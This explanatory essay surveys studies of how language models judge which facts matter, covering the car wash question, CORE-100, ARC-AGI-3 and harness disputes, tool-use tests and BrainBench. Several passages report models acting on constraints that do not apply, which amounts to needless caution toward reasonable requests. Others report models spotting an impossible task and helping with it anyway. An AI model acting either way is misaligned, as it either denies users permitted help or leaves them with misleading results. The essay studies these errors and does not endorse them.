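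The two versions of each question differ in length by at most two words. Li and colleagues drafted the texts with Claude, but people decided the right answers. Five raters answered each version, and a pair stayed in the set only if a large majority chose one answer for the first version and the other for the second. Two other people checked that only the intended fact had changed.

| | Constrained choice when the fact applies | Same choice when it does not | Selectivity |
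|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
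| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a fact that applied, so it would rank first on an ordinary test. But it ranks fourth among the models on selectivity, because it made the constrained choice in 18% of cases where nothing required it. In 63 of the 100 pairs, GPT-5.4 usually reversed its answer correctly. In 29 pairs it usually made the constrained choice both times, and in the other 8 it took the shortcut both times. So GPT-5.4 acted on a fact that didn't apply more often than it missed one that did.

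The ten models had much more trouble with questions where the hidden fact is that something has to be present at the destination, as in the car wash question. There were 16 such pairs, and when the fact applied, the models made the choice it required only 73% of the time on average. For the other kinds of fact, such as a load too heavy to carry, a flat tyre or a shop that doesn't offer the service, the figure ranged from 92% to almost 100%. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

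The models also differed most on these facts about presence. Llama 4 Scout was right 28% of the time and GPT-5.4 47%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. The models made the opposite error, making the constrained choice when nothing required it, about equally often for every kind of fact, at 19% to 28%.

The first version of the study, which is still online, drew different conclusions. It used an earlier set of 500 questions, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), and emphasised that none of 14 models scored above 75%. A question counted as correct only if all ten of a model's answers to it were right, and the score combined questions where the hidden fact applied with rewrites where it didn't. When answers were scored individually, and only on questions where the fact applied, the models averaged 84%.

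The HOB rewrites also changed too much, so a model could answer the original and the rewrite differently for many reasons. One rewrite changed a person's goal from washing the car before a road trip to getting a gift card from the car wash counter for a friend's birthday. Li and colleagues now use HOB only to show how widely the errors occur.

HOB also relied on a language model to grade the answers, and a grader can make the same mistake as the models it grades. Li and colleagues showed this by having GPT-5.4 grade answers to CORE-100. When its instructions described the hidden fact even for the version of the question where that fact didn't apply, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to that version as wrong. With instructions that left the fact out, it agreed with automatic scoring on all 480 answers.

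### What the human score can show

Nine of the ten models scored below the human raters, but the comparison favors the humans. Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions and to calculate the human score. When raters disagreed about a question, perhaps because several had missed the hidden fact, the researchers revised or dropped it, so the remaining questions were ones these raters had done well on. The raters also judged revised versions of 40 scenarios they had already seen. Li and colleagues call the human score optimistic, and a new group of people would probably score lower.

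The figure is also an average, so it is weak evidence of how well the best rater did. At least one rater presumably scored 0.867 or higher, and some may have scored close to 1. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat the average rater by less than 0.01, a very small margin on 100 pairs, and could still be well behind the best rater.

No model could have beaten the raters as a group, because their majority defined the right answer to every question and so has a selectivity of 1. If a model had noticed a relevant fact that nearly all the raters missed, the test would have counted its answer as wrong. CORE-100 can show that a model does worse than people or better than an average person, but not that it does better than every agent in its training data.

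### How the distance affects the answer

Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. They measured the probability that seven downloadable models gave to "walk" and "drive". A model's preference for walking should depend on the distance to the coffee shop, but should stay the same at every distance to the car wash.

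For all seven models, the preference for walking to the car wash fell as the distance grew, rather than staying flat. The car wash line had much the same shape as the coffee shop line, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. When the car wash was 10 metres away, for example, Qwen3-32B gave walking about 130 times the probability of driving. It first favoured driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop.

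The purpose of the trip made all seven models less likely to choose walking than they were for the coffee shop, and Li and colleagues found the same for a petrol station and a tyre shop. But the purpose only shifted the distance at which a model changed its answer, when it should have made distance irrelevant. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that preferred driving at 100 metres, became more inclined to drive as the distance increased.

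Other unmentioned facts influenced the models' answers more. In one series of questions, Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper business that couldn't provide the service the person needed. Five of the six models they tested avoided that business at every price. In another series, the person had to get a large purchase home, and four of the six chose correctly at every distance. So these models could use an unmentioned fact to answer a question, but they rarely did so when the fact was that the person had to bring the car.

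In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues reported that replacing the phrase about distance changed the models' preferences 8.7 to 38 times as much as replacing the phrase about washing the car. In the current version, they show that this ratio depends heavily on what replaces the phrases, ranging from 0.5 to 38, and they now treat it only as a rough ranking.

### Making a model state the task

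If a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it, a better prompt might help. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each 20 times with the car wash 100 metres away. Claude recommended driving in 0 of 20 runs when given only the question, and again in 0 of 20 when told to act as an expert adviser, which amounts to asking for a wiser character. The expert adviser answers also took longer.

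Jo then kept the expert role and added a job-interview preparation framework that had Claude describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order. Claude now recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs. In all 17, it had described the task as getting the *car* to the car wash, while in the 3 failures it had described the task in terms of the person. Once Claude had written that the car had to get there, that fact was part of the text it was continuing.

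Supplying facts helped much less. When Jo replaced the framework with details about an imaginary user, including that she was at home and that her Honda Civic was in the driveway, Claude recommended driving in only 6 of 20 runs. With both the framework and the details, it did so in 19 of 20. Jo concludes that the order in which a model processes information matters more than how much information it has.

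That is a large conclusion to draw from one model and one question. Jo also didn't test a version in which the person should walk, so the framework might have made Claude more likely to recommend driving in either case. Li and colleagues checked for this on CORE-100 with three similar instructions: think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, or break the goal into steps and resources. They tried each instruction with four models, for 12 comparisons in total.

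Only one of the 12 estimated changes in selectivity remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041, and that model was already among the most selective. Six of the 12 estimates were negative. For instance, listing conditions barely changed how often GPT-5.4 caught a fact that applied, but it made the model act on a fact that didn't apply about 5 percentage points more often.

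A fourth instruction told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable. Li and colleagues kept it out of the 12 because it hints at what the test measures. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 made the constrained choice far more often when nothing required it, and its selectivity dropped from 0.84 to about 0.53. A test with only the first version of each question would have shown almost no change.

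One of these prompts, which told the model to list conditions, appeared to help on the older question set, HOB, raising Llama 4 Scout's score from 51.2% to 57.8%. But all of the improvement on paired questions came from rewrites where the hidden fact no longer applied. On questions where the fact did apply, which the prompt was meant to help with, the score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

The results of Jo and of Li and colleagues are compatible. Jo's prompt helped a model with one question it had always failed, while the four models in Li and colleagues' comparison already caught most of the facts in CORE-100 and so had less room to improve. Li and colleagues also didn't try Jo's exact framework or use Claude Sonnet 4.5 in these comparisons. Asking a model to state the task may therefore help it notice a particular fact it would otherwise miss, but there is little evidence that this makes it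 better at telling when such a fact matters.

Jo's success also depended on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that the same short prompt worked in 100 of 100 runs on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jo then put the framework inside a real interview-coaching product's prompt, which has more than 60 lines and includes instructions such as "Lead with specifics". With that prompt, Claude recommended driving in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

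Jo blames instructions that encourage the model to give its conclusion first. In one run Claude began with the wrong answer ("Short answer: Walk.") and only then worked through the framework, correctly identifying that the car had to be at the car wash. Other parts of the long prompt may have contributed too, since Jo didn't remove them one at a time.

### Irrelevant details

A question can also test relevance by giving the model many facts and leaving it to work out which to ignore. Oka's 2025 library question gave ten facts about a city. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 out of 60 over five attempts, ahead of GPT-4o at 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash at 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 41.0. Most of the small models scored 10 or less.

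These scores are hard to interpret. GPT-4o graded every answer, including its own, and no person checked the grades or took the test. The grades covered qualities such as clarity as well as relevance. The prompt included no map, so there was no way to tell whether a proposed route was good.

Jo cites research from 2023 in which a single irrelevant sentence substantially lowered models' accuracy. In 2026, however, Li and colleagues added an irrelevant clause to each CORE-100 question, and no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.3 percentage points. But this was only one neutral clause, and it didn't prompt the model to do anything.

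Numbers may be more distracting because they can lead a model to calculate. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,145 requests that ask for a plan or a calculation but depend on something impossible. Some involve carrying water in a slotted spoon, and others involve refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. To pass, a model has to point out the impossibility and refuse the task.

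The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight did so less than 30% of the time. The models did worse as the number of irrelevant figures in a request rose. But these scores don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues state that they deliberately kept requests that had fooled a model and rewrote those that hadn't. This selection could also affect the trend with irrelevant figures, although the trend appeared for all four types of trap.

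Models sometimes recognised that something was wrong but helped with the impossible task anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of the requests and Claude Opus 4.7 on 13.5%. In these cases, the user is no better off than if the model had noticed nothing, unless they read the warning. Helping anyway is a different failure from missing the relevant fact, and may have more to do with how later training rewards models for being helpful.

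Wu and colleagues found that two models avoided many more traps when told to check first whether a task is feasible. But every request in the set is impossible, so the result doesn't show whether the instruction also makes models object to reasonable requests. Li and colleagues' second version of each question can detect that error.

The two tests also rank some models very differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity on CORE-100 but avoided only 14.4% of these traps, while GPT-5.4, which was next to last on CORE-100, avoided 41.2%. This may be because a model taking CORE-100 chooses between two given actions, whereas nothing in a request for a calculation indicates that the model can refuse. Neither test alone measures a general ability to judge what matters.

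### Newer models

The car wash question became famous, so newer models may have learned the answer from articles about it, but they still didn't answer it consistently. When Opper put the original 50-metre question to several newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended driving and GPT-5.5 recommended walking. GPT-5.5 recommended driving in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll of four models that set the distance at 100 metres. The 100-metre question also mentioned driving before walking, and each answer came from a single run, so the distance may not explain the change. In a 50-model poll under the same title, 36 of 49 votes were for walking.

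No results on these tests appear to be available for models released since July 2026. Models have improved so fast that the scores here, which date from the first half of 2026, are a poor guide to how the best current models would do. The reasons for the errors may still be relevant after the scores are out of date.

### Missing from the text, or known and unused

One explanation is that the training text leaves out facts every reader knows, such as that a car has to be at the car wash. If the omission argument is right, models should fail on such facts, and the poor results on facts about presence fit this prediction. People do complain in writing about sofas that are too heavy to carry, but hardly anyone explains that you should take your car along to have its tyres changed.

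The other explanation is that models have the knowledge but a shortcut overrides it. Jo's pilot gives direct evidence of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 runs of the bare question. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, Claude corrected itself in 95% of the runs. The follow-up question strongly hints at the answer, but it adds no fact about car washes that Claude could have lacked. Claude also sometimes mentioned that the car had to be there and recommended walking anyway.

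Wu and colleagues also argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but don't use it. They took requests that four models had gone along with and asked about the impossibility on its own, without the surrounding task. Each model gave a sound answer more than 90% of the time. However, Wu and colleagues re-asked only about cases where the model had already noticed the impossibility. The result is therefore weak evidence about the many cases where a model never mentioned it, which are the ones where the knowledge might be missing.

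Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for the knowledge inside two downloadable models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. They recorded each model's internal state as it finished reading a question, and trained a simple classifier to predict from that state whether the unstated fact applied. The classifier was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then took the internal state from a run where the question stated the fact and copied it into a run where the question left the fact out. This multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600 in Qwen3-14B but made almost no difference in GPT-OSS-20B.

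They conclude that the models encode the fact but don't always use it. The evidence that the models encode it is weaker than the classifier's accuracy suggests. The classifier had to distinguish two versions of a question that contain different words, so it may have detected the wording rather than the fact. The copying experiment used a state from a question that spelled the fact out, so it shows that Qwen3-14B can use the fact when it is supplied, but not that the model encodes the fact when the question leaves it out.

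The distance experiments provide better evidence on this point, because nobody stated the fact. In every model, walking was at least slightly less likely when the trip was to wash a car than when it was to buy a coffee, though the difference was too small to overcome the effect of distance. That would be hard to explain if the knowledge were entirely missing. The models are closer to Dennett's first robot, which had the fact about the bomb in its memory and didn't use it.

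Both explanations can be partly right. Text contains plenty of evidence that car washes clean cars and that cars don't move by themselves, so a model can learn both facts. But text rarely contains an example of someone using those facts to decide whether to walk, because no one needs to write that decision down. Examples of people deciding to walk because a place is near are much more common. A model trained on such text could learn all the facts it needs and still learn the wrong way to choose among them.

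Gaps in the text don't easily explain why models also act on constraints that don't apply, since a model that only lacked unwritten facts would just miss constraints. All ten models tested on CORE-100 made this error in at least 11% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 made it in 18% while missing no constraints that did apply. This caution may come from later training, in which people or automatic graders often reward careful answers. All the models in these tests had such training, so their mistakes don't directly show how well a base model judges relevance. But the results show that a model can catch every relevant fact in a set of questions and still act on irrelevant ones more often than an average person does.

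## Tests in situations no one has written about

The car wash question depends on facts that almost everybody knows. Testing whether a model can be right about a case that no writer has faced requires inventing the case and keeping it out of the training text. The ARC Prize Foundation, which is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, did this by making 135 small video games for a test called ARC-AGI-3. Nobody tells the player what matters in the games, so the test comes closer than any other to measuring how well a player judges what is relevant in new situations.

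### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. A model gets the grid as text and a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model has to work out which cells form an object, what the keys do and what counts as winning.

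Suppose that in an unfamiliar game, one patch of colour moves when you press a key, another shrinks by one cell every turn, and a third never changes. The first might be your piece, the second a timer, and the third either a pattern you have to copy or just decoration. You can find out only by trying things, and each try uses a move.

The designers tried to make earlier knowledge useless. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Players need to understand only things like solid objects, simple shapes, gravity and the idea that some objects pursue goals. Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

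Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basics, while later levels combine what the player has learned. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The other 110 are private, harder, and mostly based on different rules. ARC Prize uses 55 of these to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for a competition.

### What counts as a human score

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco to try 414 candidate games in 90-minute sessions. They got one attempt at each game and earned a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

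ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* claims that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least one person can solve each game. On the 25 public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is

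(*h* / *a*)²

up to a maximum of 115%. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores 0, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

At the launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of about ten players, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules in April, and the baseline is now the median player on each level. In at least one level, an early choice that the player couldn't evaluate could prevent them from finishing in the fewest possible moves, so a very strict baseline partly measured luck. The 100% limit also meant that a player who beat the baseline easily on every level but one couldn't reach 100% overall.

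The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but it made 100% a much less demanding standard. Scoring 100% now requires matching a typical tester on every level, rather than nearly the best one. "Typical" is a little misleading, because the median includes only people who completed the level. Only 2 of 12 players finished the last level of a game called sp80, for example, so its baseline comes from those two. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester would score 48%.

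### The early failures

No leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. In the revised figures, Claude Opus 4.6 is first with 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports slightly different launch-day scores, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first at 0.37%. Two newer models also scored below 0.50%, GPT-5.5 with 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 0.18%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines why the models fail. The foundation wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the two models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. The most common failure was noticing what an action did without seeing what it was useful for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket to the right angle and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and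 by its sixth it had seen another key pour the paint, but it never worked out that it had to use them together.

The models also kept mistaking the games for ones they had read about, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 took a game about combining keys for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy bricks, and used moves to test ideas that made sense only in Breakout. It borrowed its sense of what mattered from people who wrote about Breakout, who had good reasons to care about the bat and the ball, and applied it to a game that had neither.

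Sometimes a model won a level despite misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its piece. The second level required it to push shapes into matching outlines, but Opus kept using the theory that had apparently worked and never recovered.

Opus tended to settle on a theory too early, whereas GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on one at all. In a game based on mirror images, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but didn't recognise that it was what mattered, and went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

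### The dispute over the harness

A model plays each game through a program called a harness, which passes it each grid, returns its moves and determines how much of the earlier play it can still see. ARC Prize used the same plain harness for every model. It had seen how much a custom harness could help when researchers at Duke University built one using a few public games. With that harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that scores achieved with such a harness mostly measure the intelligence of the people who designed it.

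In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the plain harness was distorting the results. After every move, the harness discarded the private reasoning that had led to it, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and its own brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material instead of losing it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

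François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. That seems like the right rule for testing how well a model judges relevance. Every human tester could remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and letting a model do the same doesn't tell it which shapes matter.

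Custom harnesses are harder to classify. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99% this way. The harness contains no information about what any game is about, but it gives the models a method for finding out, and coming up with such a method is part of what the test was supposed to measure. The researchers also used a stronger model to replay games that had gone badly, and kept the better score. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

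Both results are for the public games, and ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on those as evidence of progress. To show why, it released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human solutions. Still, the same models got both the low scores and the high ones, so the low scores had understated what the models could do.

### GPT-6 Astra and later models

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with the standard harness on the private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long histories. The table combines ARC Prize's figures, including those for later models in its *Results*, with standard-harness scores from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

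| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

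Memory settings explain part of the rise, but scores with the standard harness also went from under 1% to 81.2% in eight months. Not all models have this ability yet. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October, scored 2.8%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its reasoning kept, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected that even a model that could solve the games would need far more exploration than a person.

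Astra's notes show that it got there by reducing each game to a kind of algebra that recorded where the objects were, which cells worked as controls and what it planned to do next. One plan in a game with extending arms reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two arms. The grid has 4,096 cells, and the notes leave out nearly all of them. Astra wrote down only the few things it needed, whereas Dennett's third robot was still listing things to ignore when its bomb went off.

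In a separate test, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, then others to fight the guards and predict where they would go. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. Opus 4.7 had no such check when it kept relying on the idea of teleportation.

Researchers disagree about which part of the task is hardest. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that seeing the grid isn't the obstacle, because models can solve some games when given the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning. Its agent cleared 143 of the 183 levels in the public games and typically used 77% as many actions as the human baseline on those levels, so it had little trouble with levels it understood. But perceiving one of these games largely means deciding which cells belong together and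 which changes to follow, so much of what the paper calls perception is judging what is relevant.

### What the games can and can't settle

When ARC Prize published the first scores, it argued that models can reason only about subjects they know enough about, while people have no such limit. Scores below 1% no longer support that argument. In its strongest form, the argument from novelty also implies that a system trained on existing text will fail to find out what matters under rules nobody has written about. Leading models now routinely find this out in the games. The failures of May 2026 looked much like what the argument implies, so it was reasonable to cite them at the time, but they turned out to be specific to particular models with particular harnesses.

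A weaker form of the argument still holds. The games are what Savage called a small world, with seven actions, fixed rules and a goal that certainly exists. Each experiment takes one move, and its result appears on the grid at once. The vet with the lame horse has none of these advantages, and may not even have recorded the floor. ARC Prize itself says that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

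The private games may also have been less new to Astra than they look. ARC Prize worries that developers could train models on large numbers of imitation games, and it has reason to think something similar happened with its earlier tests. Those tests used grids of numbers that stand for colours, and Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to the colours in its reasoning although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. The scores don't show whether Astra was trained on imitation games.

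Competition entries give some idea of what a model can learn while playing. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that was built on an open model and ran without internet access. It tried short series of moves, then saved the rules it had confirmed and the guesses it had ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. However, Frieder designed the system for this competition, and one selected version used a model trained with reinforcement learning.

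Text prediction alone also can't explain the success. All these models had further training after learning to predict text, and base models do poorly even on the first and simplest ARC test.

Leading models have clearly passed the typical tester who completes a level, but it is less certain that they have passed the best tester. ARC Prize has a suitable reference for this comparison, the fewest actions anyone needed on each level at the first attempt, but its published comparison for Astra uses the median. The score doesn't show whether Astra passed the best tester either, because it is capped at 115% for each level. Still, Astra used so few actions that it may well have beaten every tester on some levels.

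The comparison also counts only actions. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 for a person. Testers had about 20 minutes per game, and ARC Prize paid them for finishing, with no bonus for using fewer actions. Someone with unlimited time and a reason to save actions would probably explore more carefully than these testers did.

### An unusual object as a tool

An older kind of test uses familiar objects in unfamiliar ways. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) asked children and adults whether they would use a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The lid goes with coffee, but the pot would protect their hands. To choose the pot, you have to ignore what pots are for and recognize that the property that matters here is their ability to keep heat in.

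Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85.2% of the time and adults 95.7%. Language models were almost as good as people at saying which objects go together, but worse at choosing the useful one. In later results from the same research, GPT-4 scored 75.9% and GPT-3.5 scored 58.9%. Yiu and colleagues concluded that models are good at passing on what people already know, but that learning from text may not be enough to discover new uses for things.

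They drew a similar lesson from an experiment with a machine that lights up when certain blocks are placed on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered by trying them. Models given a written account of what the children had done and seen struggled to reach the same answer. However, those models couldn't choose their own trials. ARC-AGI-3 now tests models that can choose their own trials on much harder problems of the same kind.

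Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, repeated the tool test with 20 new questions, so that models couldn't have seen the answers, and made it harder by including two tempting wrong objects instead of one. They point out that in the 2023 results GPT-4 was closer to the children than the children were to the adults, yet nobody concluded that children can't innovate.

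GPT-4o scored 86.0% when told to consider each object separately, and people scored 88.2%. The difference was not statistically significant. Without that instruction, GPT-4o scored 81.3%. Relevance was harder to judge with nine objects to choose from instead of four, and scores fell to 79.1% for people and 71.0% for GPT-4o.

One question asked how to carry water without a glass, and the right choice was a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 got this right in only 1 of 10 tries, rejecting the cap because it is designed to keep water out. GPT-4o explained that a cap that keeps water out will also keep it in, and was right every time.

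Both models did very badly on a question about cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife. They chose a peeler, while 80% of people chose a ruler, which is thin and hard enough to cut something soft. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this may be difficult to learn without handling such objects. A simpler explanation, based on the omission argument, is that hardly anybody has written about cutting vegetables with a ruler.

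GPT-4o is two years out of date, so we can't infer much from these scores about the best current models. They do show that a model trained largely on text had nearly matched the average person on a task that researchers had recently thought might require contact with the physical world. Individual scores varied by about 10 percentage points around the human average, so many participants must have done better than GPT-4o. The test also listed the objects, so it didn't test the harder step of thinking of the swimming cap in the first place.

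### Models that know only old text

A more direct test of the novelty argument would ask a model that knows only text from before a discovery to pick out the facts that led to it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a current model to forget what happened after 1930 doesn't work reliably, especially when the later knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. The model therefore has to be trained from scratch on old text.

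By 2026, several groups had trained language models only on text from before a chosen date. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, whose training text ends in 1913, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840.

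The main danger is leakage, meaning that later knowledge gets into the training text. This can happen even when scanned pages are converted to text, a necessary step because nearly everything from before 1930 exists only on paper. Modern AI systems do this well, but they sometimes insert present-day facts where a page is hard to read, so Talkie's developers used older text-recognition software.

To check for leakage in TypewriterLM, its developers collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. They measured how well the model predicted descriptions of each event and asked it questions about them. A model that has never read about the years after 1913 should predict descriptions of those years less well, and if it answers questions about them correctly, later text has probably leaked into its training data. Predictions for TypewriterLM and similar models got worse around their cutoff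 dates. But the selection of events, which a current Gemini model helped to make, favoured well-known ones, so the test could easily miss a leak about an obscure experiment.

The Chinese model shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. Its developers tested it on year-by-year histories compiled after 1840. The text became gradually harder for the model to predict, starting well before the cutoff, because the official chronicles of the preceding decades weren't compiled until 1856. Other models of old text showed a similar rise, including one whose training collection contained the history used in the test, so such a rise doesn't prove that the cutoff worked.

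The gradual rise also affects tests of discovery. If people write up events years later, the training text for a model with a 1913 cutoff may include little about what puzzled scientists in 1912. The model could miss an important anomaly simply because few people had described it yet.

No published result seems to show that any of these models has picked out the anomaly behind a later discovery. By 1913, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory of gravity allowed, and that the Moon strayed from its predicted path. Einstein's theory of gravity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. The Moon's deviation turned out to come mostly from irregularities in the Earth's rotation, which had made astronomers' clocks unreliable. A fair test would therefore have to give TypewriterLM both anomalies, along with the many others on record, and require it to identify which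 one was evidence against Newton's theory.

Even then, a failure would be hard to interpret, because these models are far smaller than the leading ones and are trained on much less text. Only a limited amount of text from before 1930 survives.

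## Comparisons with human experts

Researchers can ask an existing model about experiments that scientists published after its training text ends, instead of training a new model only on old text. Experts can answer the same questions, which sets a higher human standard than the car wash and ARC-AGI-3 tests, which members of the public took. Scientists also wrote much of a model's training text about science.

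### Predicting what an experiment found

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested something close to the drug trial example in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, using a benchmark called BrainBench. They took abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. An altered abstract might, for example, swap the roles of two brain regions or replace "decreases" with "increases". The task is to pick the original from each of 200 pairs.

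Luo and colleagues calculated each model's average penalty per token on both versions and treated the version with the lower penalty as its choice. The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy, while 171 neuroscientists, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, averaged 63.4%. Every model beat the human average. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the question raised human accuracy to 66.2%.

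These models date from around 2023, so their scores don't show how capable current models are. The result still matters because, unlike the high scores on ARC-AGI-3, it comes almost entirely from training to predict text. Base models did better than versions trained further for conversation.

The models also used the rest of the abstract to judge the result. Their accuracy fell sharply when they were given only the sentences that differed between the two versions. It also fell when Luo and colleagues mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, so the models relied on details of the particular study as well as on what neuroscientists usually find.

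Questions that were hard for one model were usually hard for the others, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the correlation between models and people was only 0.15. If the models had simply learned the experts' expectations, more questions should have been hard for both groups, although noise in the human answers would also lower the correlation between them.

Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. They also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test items, and it too beat the experts.

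A more serious weakness is that scientists write an abstract after they know the result, so the background sentences may contain hints, like the opening pages of the accident report. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench. These models process the conclusion before the methods, so they can't be predicting the result from the methods as a scientist would. Both kinds of model probably learn which methods, brain regions and findings tend to go together. This gives them a real ability to judge relevance, but it may not help with an experiment that doesn't fit those patterns.

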